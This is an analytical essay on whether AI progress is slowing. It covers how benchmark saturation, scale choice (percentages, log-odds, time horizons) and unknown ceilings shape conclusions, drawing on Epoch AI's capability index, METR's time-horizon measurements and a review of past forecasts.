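Real benchmarks contain easier and harder questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the S-shaped curve to 38 whole benchmarks and 179 models. Besides each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, its formula includes a slope for each benchmark, which multiplies the difference between the two. The slope is steep if the questions are similar in difficulty and gentle if they vary widely.

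For example, suppose a third of the questions are two units easier than those in the table above, a third are equally difficult and a third are two units harder. With the same steady growth in ability, the scores would be 50%, 65%, 79%, 89% and 95%. The first gain is smaller, 15 points instead of 23, but the last is larger, 6 points instead of 3. A benchmark with a wide range of difficulty therefore shows progress for longer.

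If difficulty is unevenly spread, a score can also level off well below the ceiling. Suppose 80% of the questions have a difficulty of 0 and the other 20% a difficulty of 8. As ability grows from 3 to 8 in equal steps, the score goes from 76% to 79%, 80%, 82%, 85% and 90%. The gains shrink to one or two points around 80% and then pick up again. At that point, models answer nearly all the easy questions correctly but few of the hard ones. An observer could mistake this for a limit at 80%, even though ability was growing steadily.

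### Predicting the end of the curve from the beginning

One proposed test for a real slowdown uses the first part of a benchmark's history to predict the rest. It assumes that difficulty has a bell-shaped spread, with most questions near the middle and equally few at either extreme. It also assumes that ability grows at a constant rate. To keep the arithmetic simple, say that a model solves every question below its ability and none above it. The test then has three steps:

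1. Fit the bell curve to the early scores. If the best score was 2% at the start, 16% a year later and 50% after two years, ability is crossing one standard deviation of difficulty a year.
2. Extend the curve at the same speed. It predicts 84% after three years and 98% after four.
3. Compare the prediction with what happened. If the later scores arrive late, ability may be growing more slowly.

The signal is weak. A model three months behind schedule at the end would score 96% instead of 98%, and with 200 questions, chance alone can shift a score in that range by nearly three points in either direction. A model six months behind would score 93%, which is easier to detect. But if 5% of the answer key were wrong, a model exactly on schedule would also score 93%.

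The bell shape is also only an assumption. A few extra very hard questions would delay the last part of the curve, and they can't be detected from early scores because no early model solves them. Ho and colleagues had a related problem with the newest benchmarks in their data. Most models still scored near zero on these benchmarks, so the formula probably overestimated their difficulty.

Combining many benchmarks would reduce the noise, but perhaps not enough. Ho and colleagues looked for the opposite change, a sudden speed-up, by searching for a bend in the combined trend. In tests on simulated results from 30 benchmarks, the method still detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average when there was none. A search for slowdowns would probably produce many false alarms too.

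### Is there a natural unit of capability?

So far, "steady" has meant steady in log-odds. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. A thermometer does, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can usually put models in the right order, but he doubts that they can measure how much better one model is than another. Claims that progress is speeding up or stalling require measuring the size of those differences.

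*BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on estimating how long tasks would take a human, notes that shifting the ability scale or stretching it evenly doesn't change how well it fits the results, so researchers have to choose a zero point. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of an old benchmark called WinoGrande, while *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) sets it at the ability of GPT-4o. Neither choice affects whether progress is slowing, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't affect whether a warming trend is slowing. The dispute is about uneven stretching, which makes a unit at one end of the scale worth more than a unit at the other.

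A good argument for log-odds is that, if the simplest version of item response theory is correct, an extra unit of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of solving every question, easy or hard. This isn't true of percentages. But Lewis points out that real benchmarks have different slopes, so the same improvement adds more to the log-odds on some than on others. Even a perfect scale for answering mathematics questions would measure only how well a model answers them, which isn't the same as being good at mathematics.

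Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve, accounting for 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4%. If the straight line were right, the shrinking gains in the table would be a real slowdown. Lewis expects the choice of curve to make little difference to the broad trend when researchers combine many benchmarks. He is more worried by the assumption that every benchmark has the same shape of curve, because if that is wrong, a bend in the trend may come from the tests rather than the models.

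Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, traces the difficulty to how researchers assemble benchmarks. FrontierMath had 300 hard mathematics problems at the time, so a model that gained 20 percentage points had solved 60 more of them. It may have improved at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that those 60 problems had in common. Researchers have to check which problems it solved to find out, and the total score then adds little.

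The same progress can look linear on one reasonable scale and exponential on another. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning. A program that gains 100 points a year against a fixed opponent multiplies its odds by about 1.8 each year, so its progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds. Ord thinks there may be no fact about which description is better.

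The three columns in the table above describe the same answers, but progress slows down when measured by the score, is steady when measured in log-odds, and speeds up when measured by the number of questions per error, which rises from 2 to 56.

### Units with a meaning outside the test

One reply is to measure progress in units people already care about. The error rate is a good candidate once we know what the model is for. Suppose a company uses the model in the table to process 1,000 invoices and pays someone to correct each mistake. Over four years, the number of mistakes falls from 500 to 269, 119, 47 and 18. The first year's improvement saves 231 corrections and the fourth year's only 29, so for this company, progress has slowed.

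A second company needs the model to complete a job with 20 steps, any of which can ruin the result. If mistakes occur independently, the chance of finishing the job is practically zero at first and still only 0.2% after a year. The chance then rises to 8%, 38% and 70%. This company gets almost all of the benefit in the last two years, when the benchmark score rises by just 10 points. Both companies judge the value of the same improvement correctly, and neither needs a general unit of capability to do so.

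Ability can also be measured in human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks and used the results to express a model's ability as a time horizon. An employer can understand "tasks that take a person two hours" more easily than "2.6 units of ability".

But Lewis objects to treating hours as units of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If each minute counted equally, this upgrade would be a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. The length of a task also depends on who does it. Engineers at METR, the research group behind the measure, did tasks from METR's own work about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to be timed. Time horizons are easier to interpret than log-odds, but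 a model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable.

Money has the advantage of measuring something buyers care about directly. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) constructs a price index for AI services that adjusts for quality, much as statisticians do for computer prices when newer machines are faster. Shifting the capability scale or stretching it evenly doesn't change the index. This doesn't fully answer Lewis's concern about uneven stretching, but he considers economic measures the least bad. The amount people will pay for an upgrade shows how much they value it, even if it doesn't show how much more capable the model is.

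### Conclusions that hold on any scale

Another reply is to trust only conclusions that hold when the scale changes. If newer models are no better than older ones, the gain is zero in percentages, log-odds and every other scale that keeps models in the same order. We can therefore check whether progress has stopped without a natural unit, using a sufficiently large test with headroom. Deciding whether progress has slowed usually means comparing gains on different parts of the scale, such as the rise from 50% to 73% and the rise from 88% to 95%, and the relative size of those gains depends on the scale we choose.

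Comparing progress over the same range of scores is safer. If one company's models took two years to go from 73% to 88% and another's took one year, the second company improved faster over that range, whatever units are used to measure progress.

Ord applies this kind of check to models of AI systems that help build better AI systems. He asks whether capability could grow without limit within a finite time. If it does so on one scale, it also does so on the logarithm of that scale. But growth that is faster than exponential on the first scale may not be on the logarithm. Growth without limit on one scale can also be limited on another if the second scale has a maximum. For example, the average time between a system's failures can go to infinity while its percentage of correct answers reaches 100%.

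Researchers can compare trends on two existing scales, which both show progress speeding up, but by different amounts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024 on its index of many benchmarks, and a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's time horizons.

Lewis is not convinced that this is independent confirmation. Both measures began to rely more on long, multi-step tasks at about the point where the trend bends, and these tasks seem to separate models more sharply than older tasks did. If so, the same gain in ability would produce a larger rise on both scales. One way to test his explanation would be to recalculate the index using only benchmarks older than the models they score. If the acceleration disappeared, that would suggest the change was in the tests, although the smaller set of benchmarks would also make a real acceleration harder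 to detect.

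## Are models still improving where there is room to improve?

Frontier models are still improving quickly on tests where they have room to improve, at least when a program can check the answers. The best evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks and from estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete. Neither showed a slowdown in 2026. There is much less evidence on work that calls for judgement. Models have got better at some of it, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast.

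### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

A benchmark can distinguish between models only while some of them get middling scores. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath's very hard mathematics problems. At the other extreme, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on the old benchmark WinoGrande. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

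The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a longer period by linking benchmarks through models tested on several of them. It uses an S-shaped curve from item response theory to relate a model's capability to its expected score on each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the log-odds of that score as slope × (capability − difficulty), where each benchmark has its own slope and difficulty.

Suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 0.1, and the old test has a difficulty of 120. Three models then take the tests:

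1. Model A scores 50% on the old test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, 120.
2. Model B scores 88% on the old test. That means log-odds of 2, so with a slope of 0.1 model B is 20 points above the difficulty, at 140.
3. Model B scores only 12% on the new test, which means that the new test is 20 points above the model, at 160.
4. Model C scores 50% on the new test, so its capability is also 160.

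Models A and C never took the same test, but model B took both A's test and C's, so researchers can use B's two results to compare them. On this comparison, C is 40 points more capable than A. When models score near the maximum on the new test, researchers can link a harder test to it in the same way.

Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the models' capabilities, using the whole collection of scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't assume that newer or larger models are better. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum.

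A benchmark's slope determines how wide a range of models it can separate. The two benchmarks in the table have the same difficulty, 145.4.

| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, is better at separating models of similar ability, but the best models pass through its useful range sooner.

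The index includes a model only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. It can therefore continue after models saturate any one test. But if researchers stopped writing hard tests, the newest models would eventually have too few scores in that range to qualify.

A single number also hides differences between models. When Ho and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from each model's overall capability, Claude models tended to beat the predictions on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified but fall short of them on GeoBench, which involves images. Jaeho Lee reports a similar split in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra topped the general index and set a record of 170 on its mathematics version, but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

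### The trend and the November record

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has since risen roughly linearly, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Starting from o1-mini's score of about 137, a steady rise of 14 points a year would have brought the record to about 167 by November 2026.

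The actual record was higher. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 174, five points more than the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this score is above the earlier trend for reasoning models but is only one data point.

Differences of a few points are hard to interpret because Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results come in. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in Lee's article and 169 in November. Epoch AI had also changed its statistical method by then, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

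Using the new method, Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 99% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which is too low to rank those two with confidence. Fable 5.2's seven-point lead over the rough projection is larger than the revisions. This lead is good evidence that progress had not stalled, and weaker evidence that it had sped up again.

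### Did progress speed up in 2024?

In the speed-up that Epoch AI dated to April 2024, the yearly rise in the best ECI scores went from about 8 points to 15. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more thoroughly in April 2026, using four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizons
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools

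For each measure, the researchers compared eight curves. The slowest was a straight line and the fastest a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity on a particular date. A more flexible curve will usually fit past results better, whether or not it can predict anything. The researchers therefore judged the curves by their forecasts:

1. They fitted each curve to the results available up to a cut-off date, starting in June 2024 for the ECI.
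2. They used it to predict scores over the next six months.
3. They measured the errors, added the next result to the data and repeated the process.

On the first three measures, two straight lines gave the best forecasts overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the analysis can't establish a precise rate of growth. This matters for longer-range forecasts, because a straight line and a hyperbola can agree closely for two years and then differ greatly.

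The researchers also warn against attributing all of the improvement to written-out reasoning, because developers began using more computing power to produce answers, and more reinforcement learning in training, at about the same time.

The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Developers may not have trained models for such a restricted setting. But the index covers only about a year before the first reasoning models, so the researchers could easily have missed a change in pace.

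Lewis suspects that the acceleration came from adding long, multi-step tasks to the measures. Progress on the mathematics index also accelerated, although the index contains mathematics questions throughout, which counts against his explanation. Progress on WeirdML, a single benchmark, did not accelerate, which fits his explanation, but models still improved on it at a steady rate. The dispute is about whether progress accelerated, and neither answer would be evidence of a plateau.

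The bigger limitation is that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check a model's answers and developers can reward the model for correct ones. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without such a check.

### How METR measures time horizons

The version of METR's time-horizon test in use until the autumn of 2026 had 228 software tasks, from looking up a fact to training a program to classify data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

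1. Software engineers attempt each task while METR times them, typically about four attempts per task. METR averages the times of the successful attempts.
2. The model attempts the same task several times, and a program decides whether each attempt succeeded.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time: log-odds = a − b × log₂(minutes).
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

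Suppose a is 6 and b is 1 for some model. For a 64-minute task, log₂ 64 is 6, so the log-odds are 0 and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling in length lowers the log-odds by 1, so the chance is 73% at 32 minutes and 27% at 128 minutes. The same model's 80% horizon is only about 24 minutes.

People often misread the result. The method ignores how long the model itself takes, and a model with a one-hour horizon can do some one-hour tasks almost every time and others almost never, rather than having a 50% chance at each. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at the same task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each attempt had been an independent draw from METR's curve.

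Equal increases on METR's chart don't always mean equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Correcting for this mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era. It barely changes the estimates for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

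### METR's November 2026 update

By early 2026, the test's tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models well. METR (2026) explained in a progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, while Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about twelve hours. When a model's horizon is longer than nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends heavily on a few of them.

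METR published a new version of its time horizon plot on November 20 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

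*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The earlier estimate was a doubling every four months, or an eightfold increase each year. Because the tasks also changed, the difference is weak evidence that progress has sped up, but there is no sign that it has slowed. The trend can't explain why models are improving, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one possible reason, the use of AI in AI research.

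The ECI shows a similar trend. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, a gain of 14 points a year would mean the time horizon doubles about every 4.3 months.

The human times are an obvious weak point in these figures. For 29% of the 228 earlier tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to see how much such uncertainty matters.

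| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Allow for uncertainty in the human times | Margins of error on the horizons widen by 14% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the differences between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Any of the variations tested | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

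With an error of the third kind, a horizon of 40 hours might really be 17 hours or 92. The doubling time is less affected because an error by a constant factor cancels out. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, the horizons of old and new models would be too, and the ratio between them would stay the same.

ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out an error that grows with the length of the task. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, their times would make long tasks seem shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. The estimated horizons of the newest models would then be too low, and real progress would be faster than the chart shows.

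Changing the tasks has made little difference to the estimated horizons in the past. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, the new horizons generally fell within the old margins of error. But very long tasks are harder to include, because four attempts at a 40-hour task would take a skilled person a month of work, and a test needs many such tasks.

Tasks also may not keep getting harder for AI at a regular rate as they get longer. In October, Nguyen and Fithian warned that difficulty might level off or climb steeply beyond the existing tasks, which went up to about 30 hours. If it levelled off, a modest gain in ability could raise horizons sharply. If it climbed steeply, horizons could stall while models kept improving, and the tasks would cause the plateau on the chart.

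### A hard test that filled up in fourteen months

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Late that year, Ho and colleagues used it as an example of a benchmark that was still very difficult for models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

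Scores on older tests such as MMLU hardly moved, while scores on a test with room to improve rose by more than 90 points. The revision may have removed faulty problems that held scores down, but that probably doesn't explain most of a rise that started from 5%. A single newly learned skill is not a plausible explanation either, because the model solves almost every problem.

Tier 4 can no longer measure progress. Models saturated it in 14 months, near the lower end of Epoch AI's range of one to three years. Experts need time to write and check a replacement, and if models improve faster, each new test will be useful for less time.

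Models have also improved rapidly outside mathematics and programming. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of their runs, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. These runs were at the game's base difficulty, so harder settings may still show differences between the models. The game requires planning rather than proofs or code, but a program can still check whether a model succeeded because each run ends in a clear win or loss.

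### Work without quick feedback

Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. A researcher who chooses a new direction for a project may not know for years whether it was a good choice. Kinniment and colleagues' update therefore included tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research.

In one of these tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

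Models nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". If no design was useful, the bar is presumably lower than the standard for work METR would adopt. The ratings indicate that models improved but not how quickly, because nobody can say how far apart the two labels are. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

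Models also fall short in tests of ordinary office work. Mantell and Stewart describe how Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November test of six models, including the two that led the ECI, on real Epoch AI tasks. None met the standard expected of an employee.

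Pass/fail scoring can hide improvement, as a ceiling can. Suppose an employer would publish a draft only if it needed less than an hour of corrections. If one model's drafts need ten hours and its successor's need two, both fail, although the successor saves eight hours of corrections per draft. To measure progress below the standard, researchers would need to record how long each draft takes to correct.

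The gap between benchmarks and real work can be very large. Naam extrapolated from ECI scores to estimate that the best models had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times as long as OpenAI's estimate for its internal work (which implies about 12 minutes) and 177 times as long as Google's (about 9 minutes). He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to score them. Another possible reason for the gap is that employees sometimes ask for things that even a perfect model couldn't do with the information provided.

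OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks, though people disagree about how to interpret this. The gap alone doesn't show that progress on work tasks is slow, but Naam believes the gap is widening.

As of late 2026, there is strong evidence against a plateau in mathematics, programming and other work that a program can check. For slow or ill-defined work, METR's ratings suggest that models are improving at designing evaluations, but one task is too few to support a general conclusion. A better test would have the same experts grade work from several generations of models without knowing which model produced it. If they rated the newest work no higher than work from a year earlier, but could still recognise a better answer, that would be evidence of a plateau in judgement, even if mathematics scores kept rising.

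## How have saturated benchmarks misled forecasts?

Saturated benchmarks have mostly led people to expect too little progress. In August 2025, small gains on tests where models already scored near the maximum contributed to a belief that AI progress was stalling, but about a year later models could finish tasks that take a person a working week. Forecasters who predicted scores on individual tests did much better, although several were too optimistic about 2025 and too cautious about 2026. Some people have made the opposite mistake of treating rapid saturation of a test as proof of general ability.

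### The GPT-5 debate

When OpenAI released GPT-5, many people hoped for a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, an article for *The New Yorker*, explained why such leaps might be over. His argument had four steps:

1. In 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that language models improve in a regular way as developers make them larger and train them on more text. GPT-3 and GPT-4 seemed to confirm this.
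2. OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.
3. Companies therefore turned to later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, and let models spend more computing time on difficult questions.
4. These methods brought real but narrow gains, mainly on the kinds of task that developers had trained for.

Newport compared the change to tuning a car instead of building a more powerful one. On his website, he asked whether current AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". If the sceptics he interviewed were right, AI would improve gradually and dramatically change a few fields, such as programming. One sceptic, the technology analyst Ed Zitron, expected a $50 billion market, not a trillion-dollar one.

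This argument didn't rest on saturated tests. Newport accepted that GPT-5 scored higher on programming benchmarks, but he doubted that tests of reasoning measured reasoning. He cited a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed completely once puzzles passed a modest level of complexity. The *New Scientist* article brought saturated tests into the debate by citing small gains on MMLU and HumanEval.

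In Obsolete, Garrison Lovely responded to the reports of a slowdown by contrasting those nearly saturated benchmarks with harder ones. He cited the rise from 2.8% to 65% on SWE-bench Verified and the gains on a set of difficult mathematics problems. GPT-4o had scored 9.3% on those problems, and OpenAI reported nearly 97% for GPT-5 Pro.

Lovely also thought people were making an unfair comparison. They had judged GPT-4 against GPT-3, which was 34 months older, but they judged GPT-5 against competitors' models that were only a few months old. When companies release models every few weeks, each improvement looks small, however large the total improvement is.

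Time horizons allow a longer comparison. By the estimates Lovely used, GPT-3 had a 50% time horizon of 9 seconds, GPT-4 one of 5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon grew 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Lovely read this as a possible relative slowdown, but the second increase also took five months less. The horizon doubled about every 6.7 months before GPT-4 and every 6.1 months after it. These estimates are too rough to show which increase was larger. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes instead of 5, which would make the second increase larger than the first.

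Ryan Greenblatt took a position between Newport's and Lovely's in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. Greenblatt had thought the best models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, which would have required a sudden jump. Instead, he found the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. The faster pace in 2025 might have come from a single good model, o3.

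He therefore lowered his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, likewise called the model an incremental step, right on trend. He had predicted a time horizon of 2 hours and 54 minutes, with a 90% chance that it would fall between 1.4 and 4.4 hours. The measured time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, well inside that range.

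Some White House advisers drew stronger conclusions from GPT-5. Two days after its release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* discusses a similar claim by Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, that events had disproved the idea of imminent AGI. At that point, Krishnan had offered only GPT-5 as evidence.

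### How the predictions turned out

Greenblatt's forecast is the easiest to score. If the time horizon had doubled every 170 days after GPT-5, it would have been about 11 hours when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. Faisal reports a horizon of one working week, or roughly 40 hours, for that model, which the 170-day trend would not have reached until July 2027. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is inexact, but the new tasks would have to inflate the horizon more than threefold to explain the whole difference.

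By April 2026, Greenblatt had already raised his estimate from 15% to just under 30%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) (SWE means software engineering), he wrote that he had underestimated how well models would do on large programming jobs that are easy to check. He had expected time horizons on such jobs to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought they were about 20 times as long and possibly more than 100.

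Greenblatt's explanation is that a model can write its own tests, run them and repair whatever fails, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. He tried this on two very large software projects. After he spent an hour or two writing instructions, the models did work that would have taken a person 3 to 12 months, although the code was low quality.

Newport's suggestion that AI might not get much better for a while has proved the least accurate. Zitron's figure also looked low within months. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* puts the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $30.4 billion a year by the end of 2025, nearly five times as much as a year earlier. Revenue depends on marketing and prices as well as ability, but this growth is hard to reconcile with the AI critic Gary Marcus's claim, quoted by Newport, that few companies found the 2025 models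 much more useful.

Newport's point about narrow gains has held up better. Greenblatt agrees that models have poor judgement in many fields and that it is improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks. Newport argued in *Is AI About to “Eat Everything”?* (May 2026) that METR's chart mainly reflects better coding tools and the software that runs the models, not a general rise in intelligence. Such tools probably explain part of the trend. Greenblatt found that they matter a good deal on very large projects, but he thinks lack of ability is the main limit on METR's own tasks. Better coding tools also don't easily explain why models went from solving 5% of FrontierMath's hardest problems to nearly all of them.

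Lovely was right that the old tests were hiding large gains, but his main example, SWE-bench Verified, is weaker evidence because of problems OpenAI later found with it.

### Why early scores can't reveal the ceiling

A forecaster who extends a rising curve has to assume where it will level off. Suppose the best scores on two tests both start at 50% and follow S-shaped curves. The first test's answer key has no errors, so its scores approach 100%. In the second test's key, a tenth of the answers are wrong, so its scores approach 90%.

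| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100% | 50 | 62 | 73 | 82 | 88 | 92 | 95 |
| Ceiling of 90% | 50 | 64 | 75 | 82 | 86 | 88 | 89 |

Up to period 3, the curves are never much more than two points apart. If each test has 300 questions, chance alone typically shifts a score by two or three points, so nobody could tell which curve the scores were following. Even a forecaster who knew that one of these two exact curves was correct would need about 1,900 questions for an 80% chance of telling them apart. In practice, forecasters also have to estimate how steep the curve is, which makes the task harder. By period 6, the scores are 95% and 89%, an obvious difference.

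The curves stay together for so long because faster growth can make up for a lower ceiling. In log-odds relative to each test's ceiling, the second curve rises by 0.7 a period and the first by 0.5. A forecaster who assumes the wrong ceiling will also misjudge the pace of growth. Someone who expected a score of 95% and saw 89% might report a slowdown, even though ability had been growing steadily and faster than they thought.

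Something similar may have happened with SWE-bench Verified. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked forecasters to predict the best score a year later. OpenAI had just reported 71.7% for o3, and the median forecast was 88%. Some forecasters reasoned that scores were on the steep part of an S-curve and would soon level off near 90%. The best score a year later was 80.9%.

Epoch AI was puzzled by the shortfall and doubted that faulty questions had held scores down to about 80%, because other analyses put the error rate at only 5% to 10% and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. But OpenAI's later audit implies a ceiling of roughly 84% for a model that hasn't seen the solutions. If that is right, the best model was already within about three points of the ceiling, and the median forecast was above it. This ceiling is compatible with the 87% figure, since some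 models may have solved faulty problems by luck or because they had seen the solutions.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, contained a similar mistake. It predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the best actual score was 74.5%, so scores rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount.

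Choosing a curve is just as difficult when the scale has no obvious maximum. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-curve to the time-horizon data that METR had fitted with an exponential. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so the same results can support either forecast. In this analysis, gains from ordinary training were fastest just after September 2024, and gains from reasoning would soon pass their fastest point too. Progress would then level off without a major breakthrough.

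The S-curve fitted the data better than METR's exponential, but it had more adjustable parameters, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't rigorous. Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement that November. This is evidence against an early plateau, but it doesn't rule out a later one.

### When a fast rise misleads

Forecasters can also read too much into a sudden gain. Within a month or so of FrontierMath's release in late 2024, o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. One forecaster expected the score to pass 50% by the end of 2025 and thought even 75% was reasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The score reached only 40.7%. In Epoch AI's review, he concluded that he had given too much weight to one jump, and that difficulty levels designed for people don't match how hard the problems are for models.

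A more serious mistake is to assume that a model with a high score can do the job the test resembles. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) checked this for programming by asking software maintainers to review pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because they had one attempt each, while human programmers usually get comments and revise their work. METR still recommends that forecasters use benchmarks, but as one piece of evidence among others.

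OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. It also describes the model as able to handle "the most demanding professional work". Yet the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was among the models that fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's tests. These results are compatible because solving a puzzle and writing a publishable report require different skills.

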